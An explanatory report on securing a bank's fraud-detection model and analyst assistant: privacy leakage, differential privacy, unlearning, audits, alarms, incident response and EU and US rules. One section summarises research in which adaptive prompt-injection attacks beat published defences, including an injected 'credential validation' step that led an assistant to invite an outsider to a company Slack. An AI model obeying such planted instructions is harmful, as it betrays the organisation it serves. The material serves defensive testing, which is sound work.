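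The vectors in the assistant's document store can also reveal the text they encode. Vec2Text, from 2023, guesses a text, turns the guess into a vector, compares that vector with the stolen one and corrects the guess, over many rounds. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, but the attacker must be able to query the embedding model that produced the vectors. Vec2vec, from 2025, removes this requirement by translating vectors from an unknown model into those of a known one. The recovered text is less exact, but for some pairs of models it revealed information about as many as 80% of the documents in a test. The bank should therefore delete a document's vector along with the document.

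### A mathematical limit on leakage

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what a computation reveals. A training method *M*, which includes some randomness, is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible models,

P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*) + *δ*.

A small *ε* means that adding or removing a single record barely changes the probability of any result. The term *δ* allows for rare exceptions and should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

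This leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let *S* be all the models for which an attacker would say "member". If the record is in the data, the probability of getting such a model is the attack's true-positive rate. If it isn't, that probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ e^*ε* × false-positive rate + *δ*.

The table assumes that *δ* is negligible. Its last column follows from the same inequality, under which an attacker's estimate of the odds that a record was in the training data can grow by a factor of at most e^*ε*.

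| *ε* | e^*ε* | Most members an attack can find at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Highest share of members among flagged records, if 1% of candidates are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | no useful limit (298%) | 97% |

The limit holds no matter how many shadow models the attacker trains, and even if the attacker knows every other record. It doesn't stop the model from revealing general patterns. If the detector shows that late-night gift-card purchases are often fraudulent, this affects every customer who makes one, including people whose payments were never in the table.

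### Training with noise

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. For each batch, the program takes three steps:

- It computes a separate gradient for each record and clips it. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit *C*, the program shortens it to *C*. One strange payment can then move the model no further than any other.
- It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and divides by the batch size.
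- It updates a running total of the privacy loss, which grows with every batch.

Careful accounting of privacy loss makes long training runs possible. If each of 100,000 steps had an *ε* of 0.01, simple addition would give a total of 1,000. A standard theorem shows that the total is at most about 32 if *δ* increases by 10⁻¹⁰, because the losses from different steps are unlikely to all be large at once. Choosing each batch at random lowers the privacy loss further, since each record is absent from most batches.

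*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, with *ε* ≤ 2 and *δ* ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The noise on each parameter had a standard deviation of 0.61 × *C*, where *C* is the length of the longest gradient that a single record could contribute. Over a billion parameters, the noise adds up to about 19,000 times *C*. Dividing by a batch of about 518,000 records reduces it to 4% of *C*, but with a batch of 500 it would be 39 times *C* and would drown out the data. Training therefore needed very large batches and 2,048 specialised chips.

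Google's tests show what the guarantee cost in accuracy:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, no privacy guarantee | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

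Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so privacy doesn't explain the whole gap. The heavy loss on trivia makes sense because many such facts appear in few documents, and the method limits what a model can learn from any one document. In return, Google detected no memorised text when it tested about a million training samples, whereas every Gemma model without the privacy guarantee had memorised some.

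VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person or a document. Some documents appear up to seven times in its training data, and each copy counts separately. For a document with seven copies, *ε* can add up to 14, which is too high to be a useful limit. The bank would face the same problem with a customer who makes 200 payments. It should group each customer's payments and clip their combined gradient, which protects the customer but requires more noise.

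The guarantee also covers only the training stage that uses DP-SGD. If the bank downloads an ordinary language model and fine-tunes it with DP-SGD, the guarantee protects its customers' complaints but not the personal data in the original training set.

### Whether a large *ε* is worth having

Developers often choose an *ε* of 8 or more to preserve accuracy. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) argues that this still protects records well in practice, and better than defences without any guarantee. *ε* is calculated for the worst possible attacker, who can see every noisy step of training, but a real attacker usually sees only the finished model. Clipping also limits the influence of unusual records, which are the easiest to attack.

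Jebreel and Sánchez are more sceptical, and regard only an *ε* of 1 or less as meaningful. They cite studies in which ordinary measures against overfitting gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy. The disagreement depends partly on whose privacy a test measures. An average over all records can suggest strong privacy while a few unusual records remain exposed, so the bank should attack its own model with its most unusual payments before choosing. If it settles on an *ε* of 8 and those attacks fail, it can report that result, but it can't promise customers that better attacks would also fail.

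### Cheaper measures

Collecting less data is the most reliable of the simpler measures, because a model can't reveal data it never received. The bank can leave out names and round times to the hour, which also makes unusual payments look more alike. Removing the most exposed records is less reliable, because researchers found in 2022 that it can expose other records that were previously safe.

Removing duplicates from the training data works well against extraction. In another 2022 study, language models produced a text that appeared ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Removing duplicates reduces accuracy only slightly, but a program that looks for exact copies misses slightly edited ones, and the method doesn't protect a complaint that appears only once.

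The bank can also mask names and card numbers in the training data, as it does in the analysts' copy of the feature table. Masking software misses some of these, and the remaining details may still identify someone. For example, neighbours who know about a customer's dog could recognise the customer from an unnamed complaint about a €4,317 vet's bill at 3 a.m.

Returning only "approved" or "blocked" hinders membership inference as well as model copying. An attacker can still alter a payment step by step until the verdict changes, though this takes many more queries. Models tend to be more stable around their training records, so a payment that needs larger changes is more likely to have been in the training data. For text, a filter can block exact copies of training documents but misses copies with small changes.

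A deletion request is harder to fulfil once a model has trained on the record. The fraud detector retrains nightly, so its next version will be trained without the deleted payment, but older versions trained on it will remain in the registry. The bank must decide how long it needs those versions as backups.

For models that are too expensive to retrain, developers have proposed unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence after training. Exact unlearning retrains without the record. This takes less work when separate models are trained on partitions of the data and vote on the output, as in the defence against poisoning. Only the model whose partition held the record has to be retrained, which is about a fiftieth of the work with 50 equal partitions.

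Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the finished model until its outputs no longer show knowledge of the text, which may hide the knowledge without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed. After quantization, a routine step that stores parameters less precisely to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Developers often check unlearning with membership inference, so a weak attack can make a failed deletion look successful.

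### Why federated learning is not enough

Federated learning does not limit what the five banks' updates or their joint model reveal. Secure aggregation makes it harder to reconstruct payments from an update, but it does not change how closely the finished model fits its training records. Each bank's records are still open to membership inference attempts by anyone who can query the model, including the other four banks.

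Five banks training a model together would have to add differential privacy, and the right version depends on the number of participants. Google has trained language models for its Gboard phone keyboard by clipping each phone's update and adding noise to the total. This hides each phone's whole contribution among those of many others. With only five banks, noise strong enough to hide one bank's entire contribution would ruin the model. Each bank should clip each customer's gradients and add noise before it sends an update. That protects the customers even from the aggregator, although the other banks will still know that the bank took part.

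## Testing the whole system, watching it and recovering from an attack

Two defences can each work and still leave a gap between them. For example, the bank may sign every version of its label file while the training cluster, to save time, reads an unsigned copy from a temporary folder. The signing program and the cluster would each pass separate tests, yet an intruder could change the labels in the unsigned copy. An audit therefore has to follow the data through the whole pipeline.

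The auditor can pick one payment from last month and ask staff to find its original record in the data lake, its row in the feature table, the source of its label, the model version that scored it and every model later trained on it. The auditor then traces the model now in service back to its training data. If staff have to guess at any point, the records are incomplete.

### Ten checks on the fraud detector

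These checks cover the bank's own pipeline and its analysts' assistant. Downloaded components need the separate checks described earlier.

| Question | Evidence to demand | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write labels? | The permissions in force, and a tester's refused attempt to change an old label | A shared account can edit any row |
| Can the bank rebuild last month's model from signed data? | A rebuild during the audit, with both models' verdicts on the same test set | A data version or setting is missing, or the verdicts differ widely |
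| What does a week of heavy querying trigger? | The alarm log while 300 test accounts make ten payments a day each | No alarm, because each account looks normal |
| What can an outsider reach? | A scan from outside, compared with the inventory | The scan finds a server that nobody listed |
| Would the bank notice slow poisoning? | A simulated attack on a copy of the pipeline that stays below the nightly limit | Staff compare each model only with the previous night's |
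| How easily can a fraudster disguise a payment? | An attack that changes only what a fraudster controls | A small, cheap change gets most known frauds through |
| Can a planted document mislead the assistant? | Its answers after a tester submits a harmless false complaint | It repeats the claim without naming the source |
| What does the model reveal about customers? | Membership inference on the most unusual payments, plus a control without the model | Testers find members with few false positives, or nobody ran the control |
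| Can staff trace a batch of data? | A list of every model trained on a batch that the auditor picks | The list leaves out copies and derived models |
| How fast can the bank switch back? | A timed drill on a date that the auditor picks | The old model can't read today's features |

A rebuilt model may not match the original file exactly even if nothing is wrong, because processors working in parallel can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The bank should therefore rebuild the model twice and check that the original differs from each rebuild no more than the rebuilds differ from each other.

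In the querying test, the tester gets as many accounts as the gang has. A week of payments from those accounts might be enough to copy the detector, so an alarm raised after that could come too late.

Spot checks can reveal careless habits but are unlikely to find a few altered records. If an intruder changed 201 labels in a table of 5 million rows, a random sample of 10,000 rows would have a 33% chance of including at least one of them, and the auditor would still have to recognise it as false. Comparing the whole file with its signed hash checks every row.

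### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Several of these checks involve a staged attack, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. Testing a defence against a fixed list of known attacks shows only whether it stops those attacks. In an adaptive evaluation, the testers know how the defence works and keep changing their attack to get past it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences for language models this way. Some were meant to stop users from getting around a model's restrictions, and others to stop prompt injection, which also threatens the bank's assistant. The original papers on most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

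In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes attack texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best texts to propose better ones. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

Two of the defences were Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One successful text told the assistant to complete a "credential validation" before carrying out the user's request, which meant inviting an outsider to the company's Slack workspace. Repeating the request didn't help because the text presented the malicious step as part of fulfilling it.

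Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences worked at all, not how much effort it would take to break them. The bank cares about both. Nasr and colleagues note that one common automated attack on language models uses 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total. An attack on the fraud detector that needed as many would take the gang's 300 accounts 85 days. That delay doesn't protect the assistant if the gang can rehearse on its own copy of the same language model and plant only the finished text. The bank should therefore ask for one test result with a realistic limit on the attacker's resources and another with almost no limit.

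Privacy defences can also fail against attacks adapted to them. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studied membership inference through the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer's vocabulary depends on the text it was trained on. Removing selected tokens reduced a naive attack's AUC to 0.548, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but an attack adapted to the defence reached 0.694. Removing rare tokens held the best adaptive attack to about 0.591, but that took removing roughly 115,000 tokens.

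The bank should give its testers the design documents, code and alarm thresholds, and withhold only passwords and keys. For SHERPA's detector of poisoned client tables, that would include the 18 numbers it checks. Testers should first confirm that their attack works with the defence switched off. Otherwise, if the attack fails, they can't tell whether the defence stopped it. After the bank fixes a weakness, the testers need to design new attacks, because the fix may stop only the old ones. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, recommends independent testers with skills relevant to the system.

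### When one defence weakens another

Privacy noise does the most harm to the detection of rare cases, which are the ones a fraud detector has to find. Suppose the bank adds noise with *ε* = 1 to the number of reported frauds in each group of payments. The usual method gives this noise a standard deviation of about 1.4. For 2,000 late-night gift-card purchases with 400 frauds, the noise typically shifts the estimated fraud rate of 20% by 0.07 percentage points. For a small shop with four frauds in 20 payments, also 20%, it typically shifts the rate by 7 points. New kinds of fraud start small, so noise can delay their discovery.

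Secure aggregation hides the five banks' individual updates, which makes a later investigation harder. If the aggregator stored only totals, nobody can look up what one bank sent. Each bank could keep a signed copy of its own updates for an agreed period. If one bank refused to disclose its copy, the other four could disclose theirs and subtract them from the total to recover the missing update. The honest banks would lose their privacy for that round, and the method works only if all four copies are accurate.

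Training on deceptive inputs can make a model less private. The model has to give the right answer for altered versions of each training record as well as the record itself, so it may fit that record more closely. Researchers found in 2019 that this kind of training could make membership inference against image classifiers easier.

Detailed logs are another copy of the data the bank wants to protect. At a million payments a day, six months of logs contain about 180 million records of customers' spending. If the logs include features and exact scores, a thief can use them to copy the model, even though customers see only "approved" or "blocked". Logs from AI assistants raise the same problem. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop thought keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigations conflicted with protecting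 the sensitive information in them.

The bank can replace account numbers in its logs with codes computed from a secret key, delete the details after a few months and keep only totals. But it may discover slow poisoning only after deleting the details. The retention period should therefore depend partly on how long poisoning could go unnoticed, which the simulated attack in the audit helps to estimate.

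Because of such conflicts, the bank should repeat its accuracy and attack tests with all the defences switched on together.

### What to log and which alarms to set

ETSI's standard requires operators to log system and user actions, and recommends analysing the logs for unexpected behaviour, including drift and poisoning. The fraud detector's logs should let staff reconstruct any decision and any model:

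- for each payment, the time, the coded account and device, the model version, the score, the verdict and any later label
- for each batch of data, its source, hash and size, and the program that wrote it
- for each training run, the data versions, code, settings and hash of the finished model
- for each administrator, any changes to permissions, labels, thresholds or alarms
- for the assistant, the question, the documents it retrieved, its answer and any action it attempted

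The servers should send these logs immediately to a separate store that their own administrators can't edit, because intruders often try to erase their traces.

| Alarm | Possible attack | Innocent cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The new model catches fewer known frauds than one from three months ago | Slow poisoning or altered labels | A change in how the bank computes a feature |
| Linked accounts supply a growing share of one type of payment | Poisoning through the payment stream | A large family or company with many cards |
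| Unusually many payments score just below the blocking threshold | Evasion by trial and error | A popular product whose price gives that score |
| One person or program replaces far more labels than usual | Label tampering | A backlog of complaints |
| Somebody reads a decoy customer record | Theft from the data lake | A backup program that reads everything |
| A server stops sending logs | An intruder hiding | A network fault |

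The limits for these alarms depend on how many the bank runs. If 20 alarms each went off by accident on 1% of days, independently of one another, staff would have at least one false alarm on about 18% of days. But if the bank monitored 10,000 shops separately with the same error rate, it would average 100 false alarms a day. Alarms for individual shops therefore need much stricter limits, which make them slower to detect a real attack. Where an automatic system can't identify poisoned inputs reliably enough, SHERPA suggests considering a managed monitoring service.

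### Responding to suspected poisoning

Suppose that on 20 June an analyst notices that €180 gift-card payments at one small shop keep passing, although customers are reporting similar payments elsewhere as fraud. The cause could still be drift, but the bank should not wait for proof before limiting the damage.

It first pauses retraining, so that tonight's model can't learn from more suspect payments. It keeps collecting payments but stores them separately. It also suspends the automatic deletion of old logs and models, which may be the only evidence of what happened.

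The bank then returns to a trusted model, which may have to be much older than yesterday's. If it has kept every nightly model since 1 March, it has 111 candidates. Staff can find the first faulty one in at most seven tests by trying the middle model on the suspicious payments, then the middle one of the half in which the behaviour changed, and so on. Slow poisoning has no clear first night, so the bank should then choose a model from before the suspect accounts made their first payments. If an intruder could write to the registry, staff must also check the old model's hash against a copy held elsewhere.

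*Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, an EU training module, also mentions limiting damage by switching to a safe fallback model. An old model will miss recent kinds of fraud, so the bank needs temporary rules alongside it, such as requiring an analyst to approve gift card purchases over €100 at new shops.

Next, staff trace the suspect accounts' payments to rows in the feature table and to every model trained on those rows. They also look for anything derived from those rows or models, such as stored spending averages, score thresholds, the joint model with the other four banks and smaller models distilled from the detector. To make data from public sources traceable in this way, ETSI recommends recording at least each page's web address and collection time.

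Removing the gang's payments doesn't undo all the effects of the poisoned model, which may also have led the bank to mislabel other payments. The model may have let through other criminals' frauds, which the bank labelled "honest" if the victims didn't notice. It may also have blocked honest payments that the bank then recorded as suspicious. Analysts should therefore recheck payments on which the poisoned and trusted models disagree.

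Before retraining, the bank closes the gang's accounts and replaces any stolen passwords, since otherwise the gang could poison the data again. It removes the traced records, corrects the labels and trains a new model from scratch or from a trusted version, because starting from the poisoned model could preserve the unwanted behaviour. For a week or two, the new model scores payments without deciding whether to approve them, while staff compare its scores with the trusted model's and testers repeat the attack.

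The bank may also have to report the attack before it has retrained the model. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it normally has 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the data protection authority, and it must also tell customers if the risk to them is high. A breach includes unlawful changes to personal data, so an intruder's edits to the label table could count. Poisoning through the gang's own payments probably wouldn't, because nobody accessed or changed customers' data.

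Banks have a tighter deadline under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law that has applied since January 2025. They must send their financial supervisor a first report within four hours of classifying an IT incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The bank should also tell customers whose payments it wrongly refused and partners that use an affected model about the incident, even where no law requires it.

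### Why a model is hard to patch

A programmer can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, but a model has no faulty line to change. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a summary of an expert workshop on these differences, reports that fixing a model may require expensive retraining that can make it less accurate on honest inputs, and that sometimes no complete fix is feasible.

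Each retraining can also introduce flaws or remove them. If a company adapts a central model separately on many devices, a fix for one version may not work on another.

People may disagree about what counts as a flaw. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which can confuse face recognition whether or not the wearer intends it. Similarly, a customer who splits a €400 purchase into two payments may be trying to avoid detection or to stay within a budget.

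The workshop report therefore predicts that developers will keep more systems with known flaws in use and limit the damage in other ways. This can be reasonable. At three minutes each, reviewing all 2,000 late-night gift-card purchases in the bank's feature table would take about 100 hours, which may be cheaper than a rushed repair that makes the detector worse. But the gang may move to another type of payment, so the bank should set a date for reviewing each temporary rule.

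### What the law requires and what is voluntary

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the systems must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't specify how often a defence has to succeed.

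These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

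Even then, Article 15 may not cover the fraud detector. The Act's list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud. If the bank also used the detector's scores to decide who gets a loan, that exception might no longer apply.

Article 32 of the GDPR already requires security appropriate to the risk wherever the bank processes personal data, including in training tables and logs. The EU training module also mentions the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital components on the EU market. The Act matters mainly when the bank buys software.

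ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, is voluntary. Version 2.1.1, from December 2025, contains 13 principles, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. It requires organisations that follow it to create, test and maintain a recovery plan, but only recommends that they be able to restore a known good state. According to the standard, developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

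NIST's Cyber AI Profile, also voluntary, is still a draft. It applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published the first preliminary version, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, in December 2025. NIST planned a full public draft for 2026, according to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*, but in mid-November its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September requires US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* reports that the legal definition hasn't changed.

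NIST's current guidance on responding to incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), covers cyber incidents in general. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to add material on attacks against AI systems and possibly on misuse and malfunction, but that it has set no deadlines. The agency's workshop report warns that conventional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

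MITRE's ATLAS catalogue changes much faster. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Version 5.1.0, from November, had 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which also mentions a version 5.4.0 from February 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes further updates in April and a move to monthly releases. A threat model based on ATLAS should therefore state the version used.

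ATLAS now also labels techniques by the strength of the evidence for their use, starting with "feasible" for those shown to work in research. The bank can filter by this label to put techniques that criminals have used ahead of those known only from research. Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds were among the banks that contributed to the recent updates.

There is little direct evidence of how far organisations comply with these rules and standards. Article 15(5) doesn't apply yet, so nobody can measure compliance with it, and ETSI's standard is less than a year old. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, but the sample is small and old. More recent evidence is indirect. The poorly documented public models and exposed Ray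 servers described earlier suggest that many organisations neglect basic precautions, but don't show how many had promised to follow a standard. If a vendor claims that its product meets EN 304 223, the bank should ask who assessed it and what attacks they tried.
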